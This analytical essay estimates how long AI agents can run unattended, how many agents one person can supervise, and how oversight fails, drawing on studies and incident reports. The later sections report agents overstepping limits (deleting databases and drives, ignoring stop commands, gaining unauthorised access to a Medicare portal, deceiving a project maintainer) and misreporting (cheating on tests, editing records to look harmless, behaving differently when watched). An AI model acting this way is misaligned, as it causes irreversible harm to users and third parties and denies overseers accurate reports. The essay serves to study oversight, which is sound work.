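Two other ways of counting would make the agent look four or five times as prone to failure as it appears from the log. Averaging the length of all eight turns gives 12.5 minutes, but this counts every ending as a failure. Averaging only the two failed turns gives 10 minutes and leaves out 80 minutes of work in which nothing went wrong.

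The opposite error is to assume that every finished turn went well. If the user reads the result of turn 8 and replies that the agent solved the wrong problem, the count rises to 3 failures in 100 minutes, or one every 33 minutes. If the agent had already misunderstood the task by minute 3, the remaining 30 minutes don't count as good running time either, which leaves 3 failures in 70 minutes, or one every 23. The time the user could stay away drops from 11 minutes to about 7 with a failure every 33 minutes, and to about 5 with one every 23. The same correction applies to interruptions, because a user needs time to notice a mistake.

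In real logs, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back after another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. Counting both pushback and interruptions as failures gives a total about eleven times as high as counting interruptions alone.

*SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a study that simulates users from recorded sessions, sorts their messages into corrections, interruptions, redirections and no pushback. A message counts as no pushback if it gives the next step, answers the agent's question or adds something the agent could not have known. A question that casts doubt on one of the agent's choices, even a polite one, counts as a correction.

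The scheme treats every interruption as pushback, so it overcounts failures. Anthropic reports that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, users already had enough help to continue alone, and in a further 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, as in turn 6 of the invented log. Those last two groups should be counted with the censored turns.

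The calculation also assumes that a censored turn would have been no more likely than any other to fail in its next minute. This may be false if the agent asks questions just when it is about to go wrong. The estimated failure rate would then be right when someone is there to answer, but too low when nobody is. A user who takes over because he senses trouble has the same effect. If short tasks are easier, a failure rate estimated mostly from short turns will also be too low for long tasks.

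### Trust given and trust deserved

Olsen and Goodrich saw users' trust as a complication in measuring a robot's neglect time. Other researchers have used neglect time to measure trust, because a person responsible for a robot who keeps working on something else presumably trusts the robot to manage.

Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, tested this idea with 60 people. Each participant played the video game Snake while a small robot drove across a map, and pressed a button if the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as water. Every participant saw three runs of about a minute, two of which contained an error. Half also heard that the robot's program was meant to avoid those squares. Rosenthal and Carter used participants' Snake performance to judge how much attention the robot took.

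People who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost the game less often during the first two runs, but by the third run the difference had disappeared. The overall pattern was statistically significant, although the comparisons for individual runs were not. Players also pressed keys more slowly around an error. Rosenthal and Carter interpret this as a drop in trust, but some of the slowing may come from reaching for the other button.

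Ratings of trust, confidence and reliability all fell after the robot made an error, contrary to the claim in the paper's introduction that questionnaires failed to register its errors. The questionnaires mostly missed the effect of the explanation, so watching behaviour did add information.

The robot behaved the same way for both groups. One sentence about its programming apparently led people to neglect it more, even though it went on to enter a forbidden square in two runs out of three. The trust that people gave the robot increased, while the trust it deserved did not change. (No harm came of this, since both groups reported errors quickly and accurately.)

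Neglect time measures how long an AI agent keeps its work above people's threshold without their attention, which is how much trust it deserves. It doesn't measure how much trust people give the agent, which is how long they actually leave it alone. Mistakes go unnoticed if people leave the agent alone for longer than its neglect time, and if they step in sooner, they spend time on checks it didn't need.

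Turn lengths and auto-approval rates are more informative about how much users trust an agent, but they measure even that imperfectly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in a mode where an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action. Auto-approval rates could therefore rise sharply without users trusting the agent more. Before the change, 25% of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission checks. Some of those users may have trusted the agent, and others may just have been tired of the prompts.

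### Could people leave agents alone for longer?

Anthropic concludes from its study that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang".

Anthropic argues that the longest turns grew steadily from October to January instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. It plots a seven-day average, which would blur a sudden jump but not hide it over three months. The steady growth suggests that something other than new models contributed, perhaps users gaining confidence or attempting larger projects. But it doesn't show that the longer turns produced good work. The slight decline after mid-January also suggests that this measure can change depending on who is using the product and for what.

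Anthropic's internal figures are more relevant because they cover success as well as autonomy. Interventions fell while results improved, which could mean that people had been stepping in too often. It could also mean that the agent had improved and people had adjusted by the right amount, leaving no unused autonomy. To tell which, Anthropic would need to know whether the remaining 3.3 interventions per session were necessary.

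Anthropic's third argument compares the 42-minute turn with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable, since METR's figure measures how long the work takes a human. If the agent worked seven times as fast as a person, it would finish a task at that horizon in about 41 minutes, almost the same as the length of the turn. At the same speed, it would finish a task at its 80% horizon of 27 minutes in about 4 minutes. The longest turns would then be far too long for a user who wants the agent to succeed four times in five.

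Field data from outside Anthropic also give reason for caution. In the logs that Baumann and colleagues collected, 90% of turns lasted less than 90 seconds, and users pushed back after 45.7% of all turns. At least 35 in every 100 turns were therefore both that short and followed by pushback, so users often found something to change after very little unattended work. Some of the pushback reflects taste, because many of these developers were meticulous about details, and an AI model rated most of the sessions as largely successful.

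The best evidence for an overhang is how people respond when the agent asks them to decide. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic, so nearly all of those stops leave the agent's course unchanged. Users may approve some actions without reading them, so the approval rate doesn't show that the actions were safe. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People could probably drop many of the single-action approvals without changing the result, but an agent that went ahead with every plan would often do something its user didn't want.

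A more direct test would adapt the lockout that Crandall and colleagues used with robots. On tasks where mistakes do little harm, software could choose sessions at random, lock the user out for a set time, and have reviewers grade the work without knowing which sessions had a lockout. If the work from those sessions were as good as the rest, people would have been checking too often.

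## What does a check-in on an AI agent cost, and how many agents can one person supervise?

Whether people check on agents too often depends partly on how much effort each check takes. Olsen and Goodrich divided interaction with a robot into four parts: choosing which robot to attend to, re-establishing what it was doing, planning what it should do next, and expressing that plan as commands. A developer with several coding agents does all four, then also has to verify the agents' work, which operators in the robot studies rarely had to do.

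### What a developer does during a check-in

An agent can ask for help, but the person supervising it may not notice. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers at Microsoft Research who regularly run several coding agents at once. The interviewees watched for a progress indicator to stop moving or clicked from window to window, and sometimes found an agent that had been waiting for an answer. They stepped in when an agent finished, asked a question, hit an error, or took much longer than expected. Questions and errors needed an immediate response, but the interviewees missed these most often. Most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment also happened because operators didn't notice that a drone needed attention.

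Regaining context is harder with AI agents than with robots, whose situation an operator could largely see on a map. An agent's situation includes what the developer asked for, what the agent has already tried, and why it chose one approach over another. One of the 14 developers couldn't remember or find the instructions for one session after working on another. Seven kept text files of decisions and results, partly to help them regain context.

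Planning often starts before the agent does any work. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from the authors' own company, Microsoft. Developers drafted plans with the agent and split jobs into small tasks that they could test separately, partly to save themselves reviews and repairs later. Measuring interaction time only from the agent's first stop would leave out this effort.

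Developers also found it hard to judge how much to spell out. One told agents to use Python even where that seemed obvious. Another found that correcting an agent that had gone off course didn't work, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. A check-in like that takes the developer's time and discards the agent's work.

The remaining part of a check-in is verifying the agent's work. In Olsen and Wood's races, the operator could see whether a robot had touched its target. An AI agent's report of its own work is less reliable. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked a web agent (an AI agent that operates a browser) to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only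 two.

### Seconds of input and minutes of checking

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports how 20 people worked with a web agent on 400 tasks, such as finding a round-trip flight within a budget. The researchers assigned half of the tasks and the participants chose the rest. On the assigned tasks, people acted in the browser for an average of 23.9 seconds per task and the agent for 93.1 seconds. On the tasks participants chose, the averages were 13.8 seconds for people and 71.7 seconds for the agent.

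If these were interaction times and neglect times, one person could run about five web agents on the set tasks (1 + 93.1/23.9 = 4.9) and about six on the others. But the measured times cover only people's actions, not the watching they needed to do to step in at the right moment. Some stopped the agent when it clicked the wrong thing, and others realised that they wanted a particular brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing a different one. The action times may also be too low because some actions seem to be missing from the averages. Guo and colleagues count 1,476 human actions in total, or 3.7 per task, but report averages of only 1.6 for the set tasks and 0.9 for the others.

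The effort of supervising an agent also varied from person to person. Some users rarely intervened, some stepped in often and passed control back and forth, some made brief corrections early on, and others waited until late in the task and then finished it themselves. Guo and colleagues trained AI models on these records to predict when a user would step in. People who tried a web agent with such a model rated it 36.8% more useful than one without. An agent that pauses at the right moment could save its user much of the watching, but usefulness ratings don't measure the time saved.

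Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured how long people take to check a web agent's finished answers. They gave 12 employees of a large technology firm the answers, along with a record of the agent's steps and screenshots. Each person judged eight answers, half of which were wrong, and a timer turned red after five minutes. A judgment took 233 seconds on average with the agent's ordinary display and 221 seconds with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

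People still missed many errors after nearly four minutes of checking. They judged 73% of the answers correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came entirely from no longer rejecting right answers. They were also more confident when they accepted wrong answers with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the ordinary one.

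In an earlier round of the study, which had no five-minute limit, judgments took between 390 and 525 seconds on average, depending on the display. They took longer partly because participants thought aloud and typed out their reasons. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. Participants caught 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, though this comparison is rough because the displays came with different tasks.

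In both rounds, people gave their verdict with one click, on an answer such as "yes" or "no". A check-in timed from a log of clicks would appear to take about a second, although the person had spent minutes reading. Many participants in the timed study redid the task themselves in the browser, in which case checking the agent saves no work.

Adding 233 seconds of checking to the 24 seconds of action in Guo and colleagues' set tasks would lower the fan-out from 4.9 to 1.4. A fan-out of 1.4 is probably too low for a simple flight search, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues preferred tasks that nobody could verify from a single screenshot. But 4.9 is too high for any user who wants to know whether the answer is right.

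### Agents write faster than people read

Coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens per second (a token is about three quarters of an English word), according to *TraceLab*, a study of coding-agent workloads that Long and colleagues cite. An average adult reads about 5.3 tokens per second, so reading everything an agent writes would take roughly 6 to 9 times as long as the agent took to write it.

This nearly rules out a second agent for anyone who insists on reading everything. If reading takes *k* times as long as the run, then

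fan-out = 1 + 1/*k*

which is between 1.11 and 1.16 here. The length of the run drops out of the formula because a run twice as long leaves twice as much to read. Agents spend part of each run waiting for tests and other tools instead of writing, so the real limit is somewhat higher. Still, a person can supervise several agents only by leaving most of their output unread.

Long and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words of output for one user request. Reading that much takes about 13 minutes at the average speed of 238 words per minute, while the request may have taken half a minute to type.

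The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found several ways to read less of the agent's output. They checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was right, although METR found that agents can pass tests by cheating. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes. They also trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to the developer a month earlier, after reading every line and finding nothing suspicious, but even a complete reading is weak verification if the reader can't recognise a mistake.

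Quick reviews can miss serious problems. In a study by Ye and colleagues, cited by Long and colleagues, 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted into their code. The most common reason was that they had barely reviewed the code.

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely watched their agents at work, probably because they had handed over small tasks that finished quickly. The developers put most of their effort into planning beforehand and reviewing afterwards. Agents that run for longer probably leave more to review.

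Corrections add to the attention a job needs. Developers felt they had to review the whole change again after asking for a fix, because the agent might have changed other parts of the code as well. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and the review takes 10, which gives a fan-out of 1 + 30/10 = 4. The developer then asks for a fix, which takes the agent 5 minutes, and spends another 10 minutes on a second review. The job has now taken 20 minutes of attention for 35 minutes of unattended work, so fan-out falls to 1 + 35/20 = 2.75. Timing only the first check-in would overestimate how many agents this developer can handle.

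### Three agents at a time

The 14 people in the ParallelPilot interviews estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several AI sessions in parallel, 49% with a single session and 6% without AI. Eight of them typically ran three sessions at once, and most of the group ran between two and four. The most sessions each person had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one person who sent small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

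Some developers had started running agents in parallel to fill the time they spent waiting for one. One developer who ran five or six reported answering questions and redirecting agents almost constantly. If that is accurate, each agent took about a fifth or a sixth of this developer's attention.

More agents also meant more work to keep them apart. Eleven of the 14 divided code and tasks so that agents wouldn't touch each other's work. One had found that reconciling overlapping changes took longer than doing the tasks one at a time. The fan-out formula assumes that robots work independently, which isn't true of two agents editing the same file.

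Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a program that runs alongside a developer's usual coding agents. Its planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or would change the same file, and suggests which agent should do each task. A logger summarises each session, and a dashboard shows which agents are running, have finished or need an answer. The program helps developers choose an agent, regain context and plan, but they still review the results in the agents' own windows.

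In August 2026, 16 developers from the same company tried ParallelPilot. Each worked on two small apps, a dating app and a shopping app, using ParallelPilot for one and only GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, for the other. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of apps and tools. Each app had six tasks and a 20-minute limit.

| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
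| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| People who completed all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

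People completed 63% more tasks per minute with ParallelPilot and used about one more agent at their peak. The program's default plan uses three agents, which may explain part of that increase. The gains in control, redirecting agents, trust, and confidence about delegating were not statistically significant.

With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in control, but the participants' comments suggest why there might be none. Without the dashboard, they had to work out what each agent was doing every time they switched sessions, which kept the details fresh in their minds. With the dashboard, they did this less often, and several felt that they were thinking less hard or losing touch with the code. The dashboard made it clearer when an agent needed attention, but not necessarily what to do about it. When asked which set-up made the output easier to verify,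 nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary tools.

The 63% covers only part of the job, because nobody had to review code or merge the agents' changes. The researchers only checked that each completed task corresponded to real changes in the code. Blocks of 20 minutes also leave little time to forget what a session was about, so regaining context probably takes longer in a normal working day. But people who finished all six tasks early couldn't do more, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

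The experiment doesn't show how output grows with the number of agents, since ParallelPilot changed planning and monitoring at the same time. A case study that Long and colleagues cite offers better evidence, but from only one developer at one company. With four agents, the developer finished projects in half the time that working on one task at a time would have taken, roughly doubling output. A trial that gave developers two, four, six and eight agents, as Crandall and Cummings did with robots, would show where output stops rising.

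### From seven agents to three

Suppose a coding agent can work unattended for 30 minutes and each check-in takes 5 minutes of attention. By the usual formula, one person can supervise 1 + 30/5 = 7 agents. If reviewing the code properly makes each check-in take 15 minutes, that person can supervise only 1 + 30/15 = 3 of the same agents.

The length of a check-in also limits how much work gets finished. A developer can check 12 jobs an hour if each takes 5 minutes, but only 4 if each takes 15. Once the developer is fully occupied, adding another agent only increases the amount of unreviewed work.

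A faster agent doesn't help the developer finish more jobs either. If it does the same job in 15 minutes and the review still takes 15, fan-out falls from 3 to 2. The developer still finishes 4 jobs an hour, but needs only two agents.

As with robots, longer runs raise fan-out only if check-ins don't lengthen in proportion. If an agent works for an hour and leaves twice as much code, which takes 30 minutes to review, fan-out is still 1 + 60/30 = 3. A longer run helps more when the result is quick to check however long it took to produce. For example, if an agent spends two hours making a program faster, the developer can time the program in a minute, though checking that it still works correctly may take longer.

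Three is also the number of sessions most of Long and colleagues' interviewees typically ran, but this doesn't confirm that their check-ins took a third of the cycle. They may have stopped at three because their screens were full or they had run out of tasks they could separate.

### Agents waiting in line

The figure of seven agents assumes that each one needs attention just as the developer becomes free. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, models what happens when requests arrive at random instead. SARC is a proposed design for software that holds AI agents to legal and company rules, partly by sending certain actions to a person for a decision. Besanson borrows a standard formula from queueing theory:

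average wait = P(wait) / (*c* × *μ* − *λ*)

Here *c* is the number of operators, *μ* is the number of requests one operator can handle per minute, and *λ* is the number of requests that arrive per minute from all the agents. P(wait) is the chance that every operator is busy when a new request arrives. For a single operator, it is *λ*/*μ*.

In the example with 5-minute check-ins, each agent makes one request every 35 minutes. The table gives the average wait with one operator.

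| Agents | Share of the operator's time they need | Average wait if requests keep arriving at the same rate | Average wait if agents stop until they get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 3.8 min | 1.6 min |
| 5 | 71% | 12.5 min | 4.1 min |
| 6 | 86% | 30 min | 5.8 min |
| 7 | 100% | grows without limit | 7.9 min |

The third column follows Besanson's formula, which suits agents that continue other work while they wait. A coding agent often stops until somebody answers, so it can't add a second request to the queue. The last column uses a common variant of the model for agents that stop. With seven of these agents, the operator is busy only 81% of the time, because sometimes none needs attention and at other times several do. On average, 4.9 agents are running, instead of the 6 that perfect timing would allow.

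Sharing agents between people can shorten the queue. By Besanson's formula, each request waits 5.2 minutes if two operators share ten agents, compared with 12.5 minutes if each operator supervises five. But an operator who answers a request from an agent that someone else instructed has to learn its context first. If this lengthens the average check-in from 5 minutes to 6, the wait under sharing rises to 16.6 minutes, which is longer than the wait without sharing.

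These results come from a model, and Besanson has no data on real operators. Waits would be shorter if agents' requests came at more regular intervals, and longer if one fault stopped several agents at once.

Besanson concludes that a company can't decide when agents must ask for approval without also deciding how many people will be there to answer. A stricter rule produces more requests, and the wait grows faster and faster as operators get closer to being busy all the time. If nobody answers within a set time, the design blocks the action. In Besanson's example of purchase orders of 50,000 euros or more, the limit is ten minutes, which is less than the average wait the formula gives for five agents.

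### A reviewer who gets tired

Besanson's operator may answer late, but the formula doesn't account for wrong answers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who answers immediately but becomes less reliable as requests add up. An automatic guard scores 125 actions by a coding agent for risk, sends those above a threshold to the reviewer, and lets the rest go ahead. Turan labelled 83 of the actions as too risky to run without approval.

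The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, the capacity *C*. After that,

reliability at review number *n* = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − *C*)

until it reaches a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer has a 50% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 50th review, and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

| Capacity | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
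|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A guard that sends too few actions for review lets dangerous ones through itself, while one that sends too many wears out the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. The safest setting is in between, so sending more actions for review can make the system less safe.

Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. In the formula, fatigue depends on the number of reviews rather than on time, so the reviewer never recovers, and 125 requests in an afternoon are as tiring as 125 spread over a month. The percentages therefore don't show how many requests a real person can handle. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches more errors than the participants did in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, who accepted nearly half of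 the wrong answers even though they had only eight to judge.

Fatigue and queues could make a team look more efficient just as its supervision fails. Suppose a developer supervises seven agents that each work for 30 minutes and then need a 15-minute review. Reviewing all of them once takes 105 minutes, so agents soon have to wait. A tired developer may then cut each review to 5 minutes, which clears the queue. Anyone who timed the check-ins would calculate a fan-out of seven and conclude that the developer was coping well.

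## Do the metrics still work when one mistake can do lasting harm?

A developer who cuts reviews from 15 minutes to 5 will miss more mistakes, and how much that matters depends on the harm those mistakes do. A neglect curve doesn't measure that harm, because it shows average performance and a failed run usually scores zero whether it wasted an hour or ruined a company.

Suppose two coding agents each fail in one run out of ten, at the same points in the run. When agent A fails, it leaves broken code that the developer throws away. Agent B fails in the same way, except that one failure in fifty also wipes a database that customers rely on. The two agents have identical neglect curves, and so the same neglect time at every threshold. But over 500 runs, the developer should expect agent B to wipe one database and agent A to wipe none.

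This problem didn't arise with the compass robot, because it stopped at the tree. Crandall and colleagues gave a robot a negative score for driving away from its goal, but a scale that measures progress toward a goal doesn't account for damage to other things.

### A limit on expected loss

An operator can replace the performance threshold with a limit on expected loss, which is the cost of each kind of error weighted by how often it happens. Suppose errors of one kind begin at random, at a rate of *r* per hour, and each costs *g* per hour until somebody stops it. If the operator checks every *t* hours and always catches the error, it will have been running for *t*/2 hours on average. Therefore

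expected loss per hour of running = *r* × *g* × *t*/2

In an invented example, an agent goes wrong once in 20 hours, each error wastes €100 an hour, and the operator accepts an average loss of €10 per hour of running. If he stays away for *t* hours at a time, the expected loss per hour of running is 0.05 × 100 × *t*/2, or €2.50 × *t*, so he can stay away for 4 hours.

An error that begins once in 1,000 hours and corrupts customer records at a cost of €100,000 an hour would add another €50 × *t*. The total would then be €52.50 × *t*, which reaches the limit after about 11 minutes.

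The rare error would barely change neglect tolerance under an ordinary threshold. If the operator only needed four runs in five to be error-free, he could stay away for about 4 hours 28 minutes without the rare error and about 5 minutes less with it. Under the loss limit, however, the rare error cuts his fan-out from 49 agents to 3 if each check-in takes 5 minutes.

Expected loss is still an average, so losing €100,000 once in 1,000 hours counts the same as losing €100 every hour, although the first could bankrupt a small company. Such a company might also want to cap the largest single loss.

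The operator must also decide whose losses to count. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that removed another member from a waiting list while exploring a booking system. When asked to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. The agent's user lost nothing, so a limit based only on the user's losses would not have accounted for the other member's loss.

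### Damage that is over in seconds

The 11-minute interval rests on the assumption that damage builds up until somebody stops it. In another incident that Wang and colleagues describe, a coding agent on a routine task took about nine seconds to delete the database behind a company's live service and all its backups. The operators in Cummings and Mitchell's drone study had 30 seconds to veto a computer's decision to fire, but even a 30-second response would have been too late to prevent this deletion.

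When an error does all its damage at once, the checking interval drops out of the formula, and the error adds *r* × *L* to the expected loss per hour, where *L* is its one-off cost. If the rare error in the example costs €100,000 in an instant, it adds €100 per hour, which is ten times the limit. Checking every minute wouldn't reduce that, so the operator shouldn't run this agent with this access.

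Even someone who is watching an agent may be unable to stop it in time. A director of AI alignment at Meta saw an agent start mass-deleting her email and repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but the commands had no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 messages.

Security teams have a similar problem with attackers' agents. *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*, an opinion essay in Eurasia Review, cites a Microsoft case in which an agent went from searching for exposed credentials to extracting data in five minutes. A team that met a five-minute target for answering alarms could still have been too late to stop it.

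Wang and colleagues examined how failures change as agents get more autonomy. They drew 695 incidents from two public databases and classed 453 as low autonomy, meaning that a person was involved in each of the agent's contributions. In the other 242, the agent proceeded by itself between points of human involvement. The researchers sorted the failures into 12 types, and one incident could involve several. These six bear most directly on unattended running:

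| Type of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| People see the failure but have no time to stop it | 6 | 54 |
| Nobody notices the error before it affects later actions or people | 114 | 38 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or take over fails | 25 | 17 |
| The people affected can't undo or repair the harm | 22 | 20 |
| The agent does more than the user delegated | 170 | 91 |
| Permission given for one purpose extends to others | 16 | 28 |
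| All incidents | 453 | 242 |

A lack of time to intervene appears in 22% of the high-autonomy incidents and 1% of the low-autonomy ones. All 12 types occur at both levels, but they take different forms. The repair at low autonomy is usually to something the system wrote, such as a false claim about a person, while at high autonomy it is to something the agent did, which may have destroyed whatever was needed to reverse it. One agent, while clearing a single project's stored files, deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin.

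These counts don't show how often each failure happens. The incident databases contain only cases that became public, and a lost database is more newsworthy than a bug caught in review. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from differences in the counts. Their collection is also incomplete. Of 280 sampled records that their search had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection, although none needed a new type.

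Wang and colleagues conclude that the form of a failure usually depends less on the model's competence than on how people have deployed it. They point to how much the agent completes between check-ins, whether a check-in comes before the consequential step, and whether anyone can undo that step. Neglect time covers only the first. An operator who checks in every 11 minutes may still be away for the nine seconds in which the agent takes the consequential step.

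### Errors that pass for progress

A software error can be much harder to spot than Olsen and Goodrich's robot speeding into a dead end. In one of the 695 incidents, a coding agent wrote an access check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. No step in building or publishing caught the flaw. More than 170 apps were published with it, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

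Software is supposed to be an easier case than long-range planning. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that errors in software surface quickly and that programs can check the results. In long-range planning, there is no correct answer to compare the plan with, and early errors compound at every later step.

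The 11-minute interval also assumes that every visit catches the error. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, people caught only 13 of 24 wrong answers. If a visit catches an error with probability *q*, then

average time to discovery = *t* × (1/*q* − 1/2)

With *q* at 13/24, the operator takes about 1.35 intervals to discover an error instead of half of one. To stay within the limit, the operator would have to return every 4 minutes. Since people in that study spent nearly 4 minutes on each check, the operator would spend about as long checking as the agent spent working. This estimate is optimistic because someone who overlooks an error once will probably overlook it again.

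### An intrusion that went unnoticed for weeks

People can take far longer to recognise an agent's error than to check on the agent. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The agency saw the email a day later and took the portal offline on 15 September.

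Discovery therefore took up to 54 days, notification at least another 29, and the agency's response 5 more. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its own systems missed the intrusion. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, an OpenAI executive agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the intrusion "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

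OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, so the harm may have been small. A more damaging intrusion might have set off an alarm sooner, but this case doesn't show that it would have. If the rare error in the invented example went unrecognised for one day, its expected loss would be €2,400 per hour of running, and having the operator check every 11 minutes instead of every 4 hours would make almost no difference.

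We can learn very little from this case about how often agents do such things. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, and its review covered billions of runs. The tiny rate obtained by dividing the first number by the second could be misleading, because many of those runs may have had no chance to reach an outside system and OpenAI could count only the incidents it found.

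Delays of this length are apparently common. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. That includes the time companies took to investigate and decide what to publish, so detection alone was presumably faster.

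### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has better evidence on the failure rate because it knows the total number of runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 runs (8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14%), an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, this included trying to deceive the maintainer of a public software project.

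The average combines models with very different rates. AISI's figures imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 involved such actions (21%), compared with 1 of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The confidence interval is also too narrow because it treats the runs as independent, even though one agent left material online that later agents found and used.

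These rates apply to unusual conditions. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope.

The rate was far lower under other conditions. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. That is about 1 in 47,000, so AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times as high. Opportunity probably explains much of the gap, since Anthropic's test environments were meant to be sealed off from the internet and AISI's were not. The two also counted different things, since AISI included failed attempts, while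 Anthropic's three runs all ended in a break-in.

Both rates are per run, so using them in the loss formula also requires the length of the runs. The most serious incident at AISI unfolded over 34.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities*. AISI noticed it only when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Nearly all of the delay therefore came before the alert.

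### Agents that behave differently when someone is watching

When Crandall and colleagues locked an operator out of a robot, they could assume that the robot would behave just as it would have under supervision. An AI agent may behave differently, because its instructions, its tools and the answers to its questions can all indicate whether a person is present or whether the task is a test. If its behaviour depends on such cues, a failure rate measured under supervision doesn't apply to unattended work.

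The three Anthropic models behind the break-ins reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Help Net Security reports that the oldest recognised that it had reached real systems and continued. Mythos 5 noted that its actions would be a real attack, but then concluded again that everything was simulated. The newest stopped by itself, though later than Anthropic would have liked. AISI isn't sure when the agents in its own tests understood that they were acting on the real world.

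Tests will make an agent look riskier than it is in use if it takes more risks in what it treats as an exercise, and safer than it is if it behaves better when examined. The incidents can't show which error is more common, because they don't include a comparison of the same agent on the same task with and without signs that it is being watched. An experimenter could make that comparison by adding such signs to a random half of the runs.

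When somebody publicly questioned the agent's contribution in one of AISI's runs, the agent responded by editing its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An operator who reads the record after a break may therefore see a version that the agent has changed.

### How little a clean record proves

Most operators have no serious incidents to count, only hours in which nothing seems to have gone wrong. If incidents have a constant hazard rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*rn*). This chance is 5% when *rn* equals ln(20), which is almost exactly 3. Any rate above 3/*n* would have produced at least one incident with a probability of 95% or more, so

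upper bound on the rate ≈ 3/*n* per hour

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A thousand hours without an incident rule out only rates above 3 per 1,000 hours. If an incident immediately costs €100,000, the expected loss could still be as high as €300 per hour. To bring that bound down to the €10 limit, the operator would need 30,000 hours without an incident, or nearly three and a half years for a single agent running continuously.

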